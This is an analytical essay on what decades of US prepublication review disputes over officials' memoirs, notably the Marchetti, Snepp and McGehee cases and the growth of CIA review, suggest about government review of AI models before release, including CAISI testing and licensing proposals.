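# What Prepublication Review Disputes Predict About Government Review of AI Models Before Release

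## How the two kinds of review work

Prepublication review requires current and former US officials to submit their writing to the agency they work or worked for, and to wait for its approval before they publish. It is meant to keep them from disclosing secrets, often by accident, in memoirs, articles, novels and speeches. Agencies have reviewed manuscripts for more than fifty years, and authors have complained of slow answers, a widening duty to submit work, vague standards, and appeals that went no further than the agency itself.

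In pre-deployment review, which is newer, the government examines an AI model before its developer releases it, either because the developer agreed or because the law requires it. In the United States, this review is formally voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with developers' consent, and in June 2026 Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework for the most capable ones.

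In both prepublication review and government review of AI models, an official examines a finished work before its release. The failures of prepublication review help predict problems with model review only where they came from features the two share. For example, delays build up as a manuscript passes from agency to agency, and the same could happen with models. But disputes over what an agreement signed decades ago still requires of a retired officer have no obvious counterpart in model review.

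Officials subject to prepublication review signed an agreement to submit their work in return for access to secrets. AI developers generally have not signed one, which is the main difference between the two kinds of review. US courts have relied heavily on these signed agreements when ruling against authors, so the government cannot assume it would win similar cases against developers.

### One manuscript, from signature to court

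A retired CIA officer who writes a memoir must submit it for review under a secrecy agreement, a contract the officer signed on the first day of the job as a condition of access to secrets. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the CIA's agreement in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), its ruling on a challenge to the whole review system. The signer promises to submit any writing, including fiction, that mentions intelligence data or activities, and the promise has no end date.

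Many agencies besides the CIA have such rules. Everyone with a security clearance signs a government-wide form, Standard Form 312, and promises never to divulge classified information to unauthorized people. In 2013 that meant nearly 5 million people, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. A second form, Standard Form 4414, explicitly requires people who see intelligence under special access controls to submit their writing for review. Agency regulations cover still more people. The Defense Department's rule applies to employees, contractors and service members who have had access to its information and facilities, whether or not they held a clearance.

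The officer must submit a wide range of material. The review office's public page, the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, lists resumés, screenplays, blogs, speeches and tattoos, and exempts subjects such as gardening and stamp collecting. Since July 2024 a directive for all the intelligence agencies has covered unofficial material that a "fully-informed person" with access to the intelligence might reasonably think contains that intelligence. Agencies asked what a fully informed person was, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) responded with a memo, *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025).

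The memoir has to go to the board before it goes to a literary agent, an editor or a co-author. Otherwise, according to the CIA's internal regulation, *Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2011), anyone with both an early draft and the approved text could compare them and see exactly what the agency had removed.

The board's chair then refers the text to every part of the CIA with "equities" in it, meaning a stake in the information, and coordinates with any other agency that has one. The CIA regulation gives "great weight" to the board member whose office owns the information. If other members disagree, the chair has 15 days to take the matter to a more senior official, who has another 15 days to pass it up to the agency's associate deputy director. The passage stays blocked in the meantime. If nobody escalates in time, the owner's position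 prevails. A reviewer who wants to release a passage that the owner wants kept secret therefore has to act, because the passage stays secret by default.

For former staff, the board may remove only classified information, and it may not refuse permission solely because a passage embarrasses the agency. The grounds are wider for current staff and include harm to the CIA's functions or to foreign relations. The board takes open sources into account, but it can still forbid a passage containing a fact already reported in the press if the author's former position might confirm that the fact is true.

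The CIA's general rule is to complete reviews within 30 days, with more time for long or complex works, but it now warns on its public page of "several weeks to months", even for some resumés. The National Security Agency (NSA) aims for 25 days and the ODNI for 30, "as priorities and resources allow". On its *Prepublication Review* page, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimates about 30 to 90 business days for manuscripts. An agency that misses its target does not lose its right to object. A former CIA officer needs written approval to publish, so getting no reply has the same effect as a refusal.

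An author who dislikes the cuts can ask the CIA board to reconsider and then, within 30 days of its decision, appeal to the associate deputy director. The appeal first goes to the heads of the offices that objected, who recommend whether to stand by their objections, and then to the agency's lawyers. The Justice Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) was similar. An assistant attorney general answered within 30 working days, and the deputy attorney general handled any appeal within 15 days, after which no further administrative appeal was available.

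Appeals do change results. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked at the ODNI, submitted a history of the CIA in January 2013. The ODNI referred it to the CIA, and the review ended in July. He appealed, and by his account the published book contained roughly eighty percent of what the agencies had first cut. One can read this as proof that the appeal works, but it also suggests that much of the initial cutting was unnecessary, and a less patient author would have accepted those cuts.

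An author who loses the internal appeal can challenge the decision only by suing. Courts have held that an employee who promised not to disclose properly classified information has no First Amendment right to publish it, so the case is only about whether the information was properly classified.

An officer who skips review takes a larger risk. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court gave the government the profits from a book that a former CIA officer had published without submitting it for review. Publishing classified information, even by accident, can bring civil and criminal penalties. The CIA board presents its review partly as a "safe harbor" against that liability, which is a benefit to cautious authors.

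### One model, from training to release

A working AI model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of weights. A model's output is the text, code or images it produces when someone uses it.

Developers release models in two main ways. With API access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Open-weight release is therefore more like publishing a book. A mistaken decision to release a model through an API is easier to correct, which weakens the case for blocking the release beforehand,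 though a user can do harm before anyone notices.

A developer that plans to release a newly trained model in a few weeks could give the government the results of its own tests. This takes little effort, but officials then depend on the company's choice of tests. The developer could instead give testers API access so that they can run their own tests. It could also hand over the model's weights, which would allow the deepest inspection but create a second copy that someone could steal.

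The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, outlined the actual practice on May 5, 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out whether a model is able to fulfil dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Some testing can take place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part and give feedback through a joint task force, so model review already has a rough equivalent of the referral stage for manuscripts.

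The testers look for capabilities that bear on national security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A manuscript reviewer can read every page and mark the offending sentence, but a model has no final list of outputs. Testers can only sample what it does, and a clean result may mean that they asked the wrong questions. The Fourth Circuit defended prepublication review partly on the ground that most of its categories are binary, since information is either classified or not. Capabilities have no such classification, so somebody has to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Authors already complained of vagueness when they had classification rules to point to, and the problem could be worse here.

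What happens when a review finds a problem depends on the review's legal basis. NIST's announcement of the agreements refers to "voluntary product improvements." CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer may retrain the model, add filters, limit who can use it or postpone the release. The announcement doesn't mention any power to block a release. Laws such as export controls can give officials more leverage than the agreements do.

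A licensing law would go further. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) analyse "approval regulation", under which a developer would need permission to train a model, release its weights or offer API access. They borrow from aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear reactor licensing. In all three, the company must show that its product is safe before it may proceed, so doubt counts against approval.

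### Prior restraint and the *Freedman* safeguards

American law normally reverses that presumption for speech. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints invalid. The reasons are practical, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave most of them in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without doing so, and the state's courts convicted him even though the state conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The justices reasoned that the state has to make its case first in a criminal prosecution, whereas a censorship system puts the initial burden on the speaker. They also reasoned that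 a board is likely to care less about free expression than an independent court would, because "the censor's business is to censor". If going to court is slow or costly, the censor's decision becomes final in practice, since an exhibitor may have too little at stake in any one film to fight for it.

Maryland's record supported them. Its board had no deadline. In the one reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and final victory after six. The state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, which suggests that the board often went beyond the law and that few exhibitors went to court to prove it.

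The justices did not forbid advance submission as such. They allowed it on three conditions, the *Freedman* safeguards:

- The censor must, within a short period fixed in advance, either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing state of affairs, for the shortest fixed period that sound judging allows, and a final decision must come promptly.
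- The censor bears the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.

Two justices, Douglas and Black, would have abolished film censorship no matter how quick it was. The majority pointed instead to a New York procedure against obscene books. In that procedure, a hearing took place one day after the defendant formally contested the claims, and the judge ruled within two days of the hearing's end.

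The CIA's procedure falls well short of this standard. Its time limits are only targets, the author has to bring the lawsuit, and the disputed passage stays unpublished until the author wins. Courts uphold the procedure because they apply a different test to people who signed secrecy agreements.

### Which test a court applies

Strict scrutiny is the harder of the two usual tests for laws that burden speech, and most laws subject to it fail. It generally applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than that interest requires.

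Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. It generally applies to laws that regulate something other than a message but incidentally burden speech. The law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Reviewed officials get neither. The Fourth Circuit asked only whether prepublication review was a reasonable way to protect secrets, weighing the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest as an employer. It also held that by signing voluntarily, the officials who brought the case had waived their right to challenge the submission requirement. Critics disagree, and Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* argues that employees who sign do not give up their First Amendment rights and that the review remains a content-based prior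 restraint.

A developer who has signed no such promise could demand the ordinary tests, provided that releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, doubt that releasing weights does, but think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the output people use it to create. Even if a court held that releasing weights was speech, they expect a licensing scheme to survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, as distinct from a "classic" one such as an order classifying AI research. That forecast depends on the scheme's procedures, and a licensing office modelled on the CIA's board would have no deadline for its reviews, which could weaken its defence in court.

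## The Marchetti book and its 339 deletions

Courts began treating secrecy agreements as a special case because of Victor Marchetti, who resigned from the CIA in 1969 after almost fourteen years. As executive assistant to the agency's deputy director, he had seen secrets that very few employees saw. In March 1972 the CIA obtained a draft of his article for *Esquire* and an outline of a book. Its lawyers thought criminal law would be useless once the material was in print, so they proposed enforcing his secrecy agreement as a contract, much as companies enforce promises to protect industrial processes. John Warner, then the CIA's deputy general counsel, recalls in *The Marchetti Case* admitting to the White House that the government had no precedent for this.

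Judge Albert Bryan, of the federal trial court in Alexandria, Virginia, signed a temporary order on April 18 without hearing from Marchetti, because the CIA feared he would go to the press if warned. After a one-day trial in May, Bryan permanently ordered him to submit anything he wrote about the CIA or intelligence, and not to release any of it without approval.

### Why the agreement covered only classified material

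On appeal, Marchetti relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Fourth Circuit thought his case was different because he had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had promised to keep them. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth reasoned that the president needs secrecy to conduct foreign affairs, and that Congress had told the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources and methods. He considered requiring employees to promise secrecy a reasonable way to protect them, since punishment after publication might come too late, given the possible harm.

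This argument justified protecting secrets, so it did not extend to unclassified information. Marchetti's original agreement covered only classified material, but an oath he signed on leaving covered the agency's operations and personnel in general. The court said it would not enforce the oath against unclassified information. Haynsworth wrote that Marchetti "did not surrender his First Amendment right of free speech" by signing the agreement, and the court told Bryan to narrow his order.

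Marchetti could repeat classified information that had already become public, like anyone else. Rumour and speculation did not count as public, because a former official who repeated them could confirm what had been only a guess.

The court also made prompt action a condition of enforcing the agreement. Haynsworth wrote that the longest time for a response "should not exceed thirty days", since undue delay would make the restraint less reasonable. But silence did not count as approval, so an author who heard nothing would have had to sue. The officials who brought *Edgar v. Haines* complained of much longer waits. Executive Order 14409 also uses a period of up to thirty days for government access to AI models before release.

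Haynsworth cited *Freedman* in support of court review but, unlike *Freedman*, made the author bring the case. He expected few lawsuits because a judge would decide only whether the information was classified and whether it had already entered the public domain. The judge could not review whether an official had been right to classify it. Haynsworth reasoned that a detail that looks trivial may matter to someone who knows the wider picture, and that judges lack that knowledge. Judge Craven disagreed on this point and would have let authors challenge a classification with clear and convincing evidence that it was arbitrary, since protecting reasonable secrets did not require protecting "the frivolous and the absurd".

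The Supreme Court declined to hear the case by six votes to three, the Knoxville Journal reported.

### From 339 deletions to 26

Marchetti wrote the book with John Marks, a former State Department employee who had also promised not to disclose classified information. They submitted 517 pages on August 27, 1973, and the CIA replied on the thirtieth day with a list of 339 deletions, ranging from single words to whole pages. In his introduction to the published book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* (1974), Melvin Wulf, the authors' lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, put the total at 15 to 20 percent of the manuscript. Warner gives the number as 359 in one place but later uses 339, as do the court and the publisher.

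The two sides met for a day in October. The CIA offered to allow some passages if the authors attributed them to press reports, or replaced a named country with a general region. The authors refused every change. The CIA then withdrew 114 of its demands anyway, and later another 57, which left 168. Haynsworth, in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), mentions 29 more withdrawals, which would have left 139. But he also writes that 168 remained, and Warner lists only the 114 and the 57, so the 29 is probably an error or a double count.

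The authors and their publisher, Knopf, sued for permission to print the remaining 168 passages. At the trial in early 1974, the CIA's four deputy directors testified that every passage contained classified information. For most passages, they could not say who had classified the information, because the rules then had not required officials to record their names. The CIA also produced documents stamped "Top Secret", many of which were blacked out except for the sentence or paragraph that matched a deletion.

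Bryan wanted proof that an official had consciously decided to classify each deleted item. A stamp on a whole document did not show this, because a secret document can contain harmless details. He suspected that the deputy directors were classifying passages after reading the manuscript, which they denied. He upheld only the 26 deletions for which the documents showed a specific decision. One fell under a directive that made the locations of certain listening stations secret.

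Bryan ruled that the CIA had not proved its case on the other 142 deletions. According to the publisher's note in the book, he cleared 140 passages and parts of two others, which fits the court's figure, although the book's introductions give the number of upheld deletions as 27. His ruling shows that the CIA had poor records of its own classification decisions, not that the 142 passages were harmless, since he accepted that some of them were sensitive.

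Bryan suspended his ruling while the government appealed. Knopf published the book in 1974 with blanks for all 168 passages that the CIA still wanted deleted, and printed in bold the 171 that it had agreed to restore.

| Stage | Passages still cut |
|---|---:|
| CIA's first list, September 1973 | 339 |
| After the CIA withdraws 114 | 225 |
| After the CIA withdraws another 57 | 168 |
| Bryan's ruling, March 1974 (suspended during the appeal) | 26 |
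| After the appeal and final order, 1975 | 168 |
| After the CIA declassifies 27, by 1981 | 141 |

### Did the CIA ask for too much, or give up real secrets?

The CIA dropped half of the 339 deletions it had requested without getting any changes from the authors. It may have asked for too many, or it may have let real secrets be published to protect more important ones.

Warner's account supports the first explanation for the 114. During the review, CIA staff identified classified items that were too widely known for publication to do serious harm. William Colby, by then the CIA's director, decided to list them anyway and withdraw the "softer" ones later, possibly at trial. Some reviewers, particularly at other agencies, also cut three or four pages where removing a few names or sentences would have been enough. Warner's admission is strong evidence because he was defending the CIA's conduct.

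Some of the restored passages were clearly harmless. In the 1980 edition of Marchetti and Marks, the columnist Anthony Lewis points out that the CIA had tried to cut a mention that Richard Helms, then its director, mispronounced the name of the Malagasy Republic, and a sentence saying that Chile would hold an election the following September and that Salvador Allende was a leading candidate. Lewis opposed the censorship and picked striking examples, so these passages may not be typical.

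The 57 are harder to explain. The CIA withdrew them after its deputy directors and lawyers had considered what they would face on the witness stand. Some may have been real secrets that the CIA could not defend without exposing more. Going to court was also a security risk, since clerks and stenographers saw classified evidence. The court later lost the record of the first trial.

But withdrawing a deletion that protected a real secret was also risky. Warner had warned Colby that the authors would publicise any deletion the CIA withdrew, and that readers would take the original objection as confirmation that the passage was true. The bold type in the book had this effect. Neither Warner nor the court opinions identify a restored passage that did damage.

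The evidence therefore favours the first explanation, at least for the 114, which make up two-thirds of the passages the CIA gave up. They were probably classified, as the CIA said, but many were not worth withholding. The injunction allowed the CIA to remove anything classified, so it had little reason to ask whether each cut was necessary until it had to defend them in court. If officials reviewing an AI model did not have to justify each demand at the start, they would have a similar incentive to demand every possible safeguard and bargain later.

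### Why the appeals court reversed the ruling

In February 1975, eight months after hearing the appeal, the Fourth Circuit set aside Bryan's ruling. Haynsworth conceded that the court's earlier opinion might have misled Bryan into demanding too much proof. Under the presumption of regularity, courts normally assume that officials have done their duty, which includes classifying documents that contain secrets. So if a document has a classification stamp, and the passage reveals information that the rules require officials to classify, a judge must presume that someone did classify that information, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The CIA did not have to identify who classified it or prove when. The presumption made up for nearly all the evidence that Bryan had found missing.

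The authors did gain some protection. In October 1974 Congress had amended the Freedom of Information Act to let judges decide whether the government had classified a document properly. Haynsworth reasoned that authors should be free to publish anything that an ordinary citizen could force the CIA to release. Judges now had to find that the information was both classified and "classifiable", meaning that it met the criteria in the president's order on classification. Even the lowest level, "Confidential", required a reasonable expectation of damage to national security. Lewis's claim that a stamp on the document was now enough leaves out this requirement. The protection was weak, though, because a judge could rely on the CIA's testimony without seeing the full document.

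Haynsworth's opinion also held that only official disclosure made classified information public, because readers may doubt an anonymous report but will believe a former official who repeats it. He also worried that officials would leak secrets and then cite the leaks. The authors had offered magazine articles as proof that information was already public, and Marks had refused five times to say whether he was the source for them, invoking his right against self-incrimination. But the rule applied even to authors whom nobody suspected of leaking. The Supreme Court quoted this part of the opinion in *United States v. Zubaydah* in 2022, according to the list of later citations in Syfert's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*.

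The Center for National Security Studies, a research group, later sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the deleted passages. One concerned an American listening station, which news articles and congressional hearings had placed at Sidi Yahia in Morocco. In 1981 Judge Oliver Gasch ruled that these reports were not official disclosure, so the CIA could keep the passage secret. *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book* (Publishers Weekly, 1981) pointed out that his published opinion described what the passage was about.

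The Fourth Circuit had sent the 142 disputed passages back to Bryan for new findings. He issued a final order in October 1975, nearly 26 months after the authors submitted the manuscript, and neither side appealed. Knopf's lawyer said the case had already cost more than $150,000 in legal fees. The CIA had met the thirty-day limit for its first answer, but no limit applied to the dispute that followed.

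Haynsworth's view of the agreement had also become stricter. In 1972 he wrote that Marchetti had not surrendered his right of free speech by signing it, but in 1975 he wrote that an employee who signed had "effectively relinquished his First Amendment rights" over classified information learned on the job.

### What the CIA must show a judge

In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required more of the CIA. Ralph McGehee, a former officer, had submitted an article in March 1981 accusing the agency of deceiving the world about the conflict in El Salvador. The CIA replied in four days, cutting passages it classified as "Secret", the middle of the three levels, because they named countries where it had bases or described an operation in Indonesia. McGehee published the article without them and sued.

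Judge Patricia Wald wrote in *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) that a judge must examine the classification afresh but defer to the CIA's judgment about what harm publication would do. The agency must explain each cut with "reasonable specificity" and show a logical connection between the deleted information and the reason for classifying it. Without that explanation, the judge may not rely on the presumption of regularity. The judge would normally read the CIA's explanation in private, but the author could respond to it because he already knew what the deleted passages said.

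Once the CIA has given its reasons, the judge asks only whether they are "rational and plausible". McGehee lost under this test. The CIA's sworn statements described how the passages could expose sources and cause diplomatic setbacks, and the court found these risks serious enough, though not certain. A judge applying this test would catch an agency that gave no reason or an absurd one, but would be much less likely to catch one that exaggerated a real risk.

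Wald added in a footnote that the CIA would face "a much heavier burden" if it asked a court to forbid publication. McGehee had obeyed the CIA's decision, so the government had not needed an injunction. Judge MacKinnon, who otherwise largely agreed with the ruling, thought the two situations were essentially the same.

In a separate statement, Wald objected that nobody in this system weighed the public's need to know against the risk to security. An earlier executive order had provided for declassifying information when the public interest outweighed the likely damage, but a later order dropped that provision. She did not think judges had the authority to do this weighing, and she wanted another part of government to do it. AI review could have the same gap if officials tested only for dangerous capabilities and nobody had to consider what users would lose from a delayed release.

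## Snepp and the spread of review beyond the CIA

Marchetti and McGehee argued with the CIA over whether particular passages were classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp even though the government did not claim that his book contained anything classified. The Court treated failing to submit a manuscript as the offence, whatever the manuscript contained.

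Snepp signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA in 1968. He promised not to disclose classified information without authorization and not to publish anything about the CIA or intelligence activities without the agency's prior approval. After leaving in 1976, he published *Decent Interval*, about CIA activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The trial judge found that he had misled CIA officials into believing he would submit the manuscript.

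Snepp's lawyers asked whether the government claimed that the book contained classified information. The government said it did not, "for the purpose of this action". The judge then stopped the lawyers from exploring the question at trial. As a result, no court decided whether the book revealed secrets.

### Why Snepp lost his earnings

The trial judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review and placed his profits in a constructive trust, which meant he had to hand them over to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The Fourth Circuit upheld the order on future writing but removed the trust, because it thought Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish unclassified information. That left the government with token damages and the chance to seek punitive damages from a jury if it could prove he had deceived the agency.

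The Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three. The majority reasoned in an unsigned opinion that Snepp owed the CIA a chance to check the manuscript, and that he broke this duty by publishing without review. A former officer who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the CIA, which knows more about its sources, would have recognised as harmful. The majority also cited testimony from the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, that sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book "and others like it". It preferred the trust to punitive damages because proving deception to a jury might force the CIA to reveal more secrets.

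Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the CIA would have had to clear an unclassified book without changes, so Snepp's profits came from writing he had a right to publish, not from skipping the review. Stevens compared the agreement to an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, which courts enforce only if its length and scope are reasonable. Snepp's promise had no end date. Turner's evidence also had gaps, because the judge had barred Snepp's lawyers from asking Turner which other books he meant and whether any source had left because of *Decent Interval*.

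The dissenters also objected to the procedure. The government had asked the justices to consider the trust only if they agreed to hear Snepp's appeal, and had said that punitive damages seemed sufficient. The majority rejected Snepp's First Amendment argument in a footnote and gave the government the stronger remedy, without full briefing or oral argument. Stevens could find no earlier case in which the Court had done this.

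The majority had a good reason to require submission, because an officer cannot always tell which detail would identify a source. That is a weaker reason for taking everything Snepp earned, because he could have kept the money by submitting the same text. Punitive damages would have punished Snepp for lying about his plans, and Stevens thought the government could prove the lie without revealing secrets.

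Two of the majority's footnotes mattered later. In one, the majority said that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without a signed agreement. Agencies could cite this to support review rules imposed by regulation, though it concerned employees, not outsiders. In the other, the majority denied that it was permitting censorship, reasoning that the CIA "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction" if it and Snepp had disagreed, but McGehee later had to bring the lawsuit himself.

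After *Snepp*, the scope of the duty to submit writing for review mattered as much as the rules on what an agency could cut. Each time an agency widened that duty, more authors risked losing their earnings from writing that contained no secrets.

### Directive 84 and the form that was already in use

When the Court decided *Snepp*, the CIA and the NSA were the only intelligence agencies that required former employees to submit their writing for review, according to Edgar, Immerman, Goodman and colleagues' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which began *Edgar v. Haines*. On March 11, 1983, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 84, which required everyone with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), intelligence kept under special access controls, to sign an agreement that included prepublication review.

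In *Effect of National Security Decision Directive-84, Safeguarding National Security Information* (1983), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted the people affected by the directive. Outside the CIA and NSA, 112,660 federal employees and 15,090 contractor employees had access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

Members of both parties objected. Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican, proposed delaying the review requirement until Congress had considered it, and both houses agreed in November 1983. Representative Jack Brooks, a Democrat, then introduced a bill to forbid most agencies from requiring review. Reagan suspended the requirement before the committee voted on the bill, and the committee dropped the bill. The GAO dates the suspension to February 15, 1984. Edgar and his fellow plaintiffs date it to March 20, the day before the committee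 was due to consider the bill, but the GAO was reporting within months of the event.

The suspension Congress had won changed very little, because agencies kept using Form 4193, which people with SCI access had been signing since 1981 and which already contained a lifetime review clause. In *Polygraph and Prepublication Review Policies of Federal Agencies* (1984), the GAO reported that almost all of the 119,000 federal employees with SCI access had signed such agreements by the end of 1983. The number of signers kept growing because people remained bound after they lost their access or left the government. The GAO's *Information Security* (1989) reported that about 594,000 federal and contractor employees had signed by the end of 1987, and concluded that the suspension "had little effect".

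Congress tried again in December 1987 by cutting off funds for Form 4193 and the general secrecy form if they used the word "classifiable". That word had helped authors in the Marchetti litigation, but in the forms it extended the promise of secrecy to information that nobody had yet classified. The GAO's *Information Security* (1991) recounts that a federal judge held that the funding ban intruded on the president's powers, but also that the undefined word restricted too much speech. The government removed the word and reissued the forms, but kept lifetime review for people with SCI access.

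### More people

Other agencies later adopted lifetime review. By 2008 the DIA required employees, as a condition of employment, to agree to prepublication review "during and after employment" (Casey 2015). By 2019, according to the *Edgar* complaint, every US intelligence agency imposed a lifetime review duty on at least some former employees.

The main change at the Defense Department was that a review duty generally limited to the period of employment became permanent. The GAO found that in 1983 twelve agencies, of which Defense was by far the largest, already had review rules covering more than 3.4 million employees, but those rules generally ended when the employee left. According to the complaint, 111,167 people at Defense had a lifetime duty in 1983, and 2.9 million had one by 2019. The first number covers employees with SCI access, and the second covers the whole workforce.

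The argument for extending review to more people is that anyone who has seen a secret can reveal it. A diplomat who reads an intercepted message can expose its source as easily as a CIA officer can, so Directive 84 sensibly based the duty to submit writing for review on a person's access rather than on which agency employed them. The argument is much weaker for people who never had access to secrets.

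The GAO's figures on leaks also give prepublication review limited support. Agencies reported 328 known leaks of classified information from 1978 to 1982, and only 21 came through employees' writings or speeches. They reported another 321 in 1986 and 1987, including ten through current employees' publications and none through former employees' publications. These figures exclude the CIA and don't measure how many leaks review prevented. But they suggest that review could not have blocked most leaks, since someone who deliberately passes a secret to a reporter will not submit it for approval first.

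### More kinds of writing

The CIA worded the duty broadly from the start, and Snepp's 1968 agreement already covered any information about the agency. The range of material that people submitted grew. John Hedley, who chaired the CIA's review board, lists some of it in *Reviewing the Work of CIA Authors* (1998), an article for the agency's journal: op-eds, one-page letters to the editor, theses, book reviews, a cookbook of recipes collected by CIA officers and their spouses, and a spy video game that the former director William Colby wrote with a KGB general. The rules also covered scripts and outlines for talks.

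A text can need review because of its subject, even if it never mentions the CIA. Hedley gives the example of a retired analyst who had served on a Balkan task force and would need review for an article on US policy toward Bosnia. Even a text for one reader can need review, because under the CIA's 2011 regulation an author "publishes" a personal work by communicating information to one or more people. The board received enough résumés to set up a separate unit for them, according to the CIA's *PRB Manual* (2019).

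The government defends this breadth by arguing that authors make honest mistakes. The CIA's *Keeping Secrets Safe* warns that officers may describe events they believe are public knowledge but that the government has never officially released. They can make this mistake in a résumé as easily as in a memoir, for example by naming a programme or the place where they worked. In *Edgar v. Haines*, the Fourth Circuit also answered complaints of overbreadth by pointing out that a wide duty to submit need not mean wide cuts. The board's manual partly supports this by giving novelists more freedom than memoirists to refer to CIA stations abroad. But someone who writes an innocent op-ed still has to wait for an answer, and by then the piece may no longer be timely.

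### More grounds for cutting

In *Snepp*, Stevens assumed that the CIA could remove only classified information from a former officer's book. The CIA still applies that limit to former staff, but other agencies do not. According to Judge Niemeyer's opinion in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), Defense reviewers also look for export-controlled and "other protected information". They may protect unclassified details that could together expose something classified. Under the ODNI's 2016 rule, which covered both current and former employees, the aims of review included preventing harm to the ODNI's mission and to foreign relations.

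The amount of classified information also grew. Officials made 16 million classification decisions in 1980 and 49.5 million in 2017, according to the *Edgar* complaint. These figures overstate the growth in secrets because they count each time an official copied or summarised an existing secret in a new document. Even so, a reviewer in 2017 had many more marked documents to compare with a manuscript.

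The CIA has a fairly strong argument for having wider grounds for blocking publication by current staff. An analyst whose job is to support arms control negotiators could undermine them by publishing a personal view of the talks, and policymakers may stop trusting an agency's unwelcome findings if its analysts campaign on policy. But this argument no longer applies once an employee leaves, so it cannot justify wider grounds for former officials.

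Reviewers justify cutting unclassified details with the "mosaic" argument, which holds that someone could combine harmless facts to work out a secret. This does happen, but the argument has no obvious limit, and reviewers of AI models could make much the same argument about individually harmless capabilities. According to the manual's notes of a September 2006 meeting with the board, Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, called it "our weakest argument" because the agency could use it to remove any sentence it chose. He wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever made the argument. He also warned that the CIA's internal processes, if left alone, would push the line between secret and public "way out in the gray area". Hayden ran the agency and wanted to take authors who evaded review to court, so he had no evident reason to exaggerate the agency's tendency to cut too much.

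The grounds for withholding material have sometimes narrowed. In 1997 Duane Clarridge, a former senior officer, published a memoir that described his career assignment by assignment. While reviewing it, the board relaxed a Cold War restriction and began letting former officers say where they had served, unless the location itself was sensitive. Other retired officers then used the book as a guide to what they could write. The standard can also tighten, and Hedley acknowledged that the board might later forbid a passage it had once allowed if relations with the country concerned had changed.

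### The CIA board's workload

Until the mid-1970s, the CIA's Office of Security usually read the few manuscripts that arrived. The agency set up its review board for current employees in 1976 and extended the board's authority to former employees the next year. The figures below come from Hedley, the GAO, and the *Edgar* complaint, which draws on CIA records and a draft report by the CIA's inspector general. The figure for 1989–90 is the GAO's total for all agencies minus the sum of its breakdown, which leaves out the CIA.

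| Period | CIA workload |
|---|---:|
| Mid-1970s | about 1,000 pages a year |
| 1977 | 43 submissions |
| October 1989 to March 1990 | 194 items in six months |
| About 1998 | more than 300 reviews a year |
| 2014 | 150,000 pages |
| 2015 | more than 8,400 submissions |

Submissions grew almost 200-fold between 1977 and 2015. The 1977 figure is low because the board had just begun to handle former employees' work. The 2015 total also includes about 5,000 items that were not manuscripts, so part of the rise since 1998 may reflect résumés and other short pieces. But the number of pages grew about 150-fold, which short pieces alone could not explain. Retired officers were also writing more books. *The Right to Write*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes an "unprecedented number" of memoirs and similar works after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

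Staffing is harder to trace. Hedley had a staff of five in 1998, and the board members who represented the CIA's directorates rarely met as a group. The CIA created a full-time board in 2007, according to the board's chairman in Intelligence Community News' *How the CIA's Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*. He said the agency had given the board many people and a lot of funding, but he gave no numbers.

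The increase, whatever its size, did not keep reviews fast. In 1983 the board's chairman told Congress that the average review took 13 days and that almost all met the 30-day limit. By the time of the inspector general's draft report, the CIA expected reviews of book-length manuscripts to take more than a year. The draft attributed this to the manuscripts' complexity and a large backlog, and described the board as "struggling" to be timely and, to some extent, thorough.

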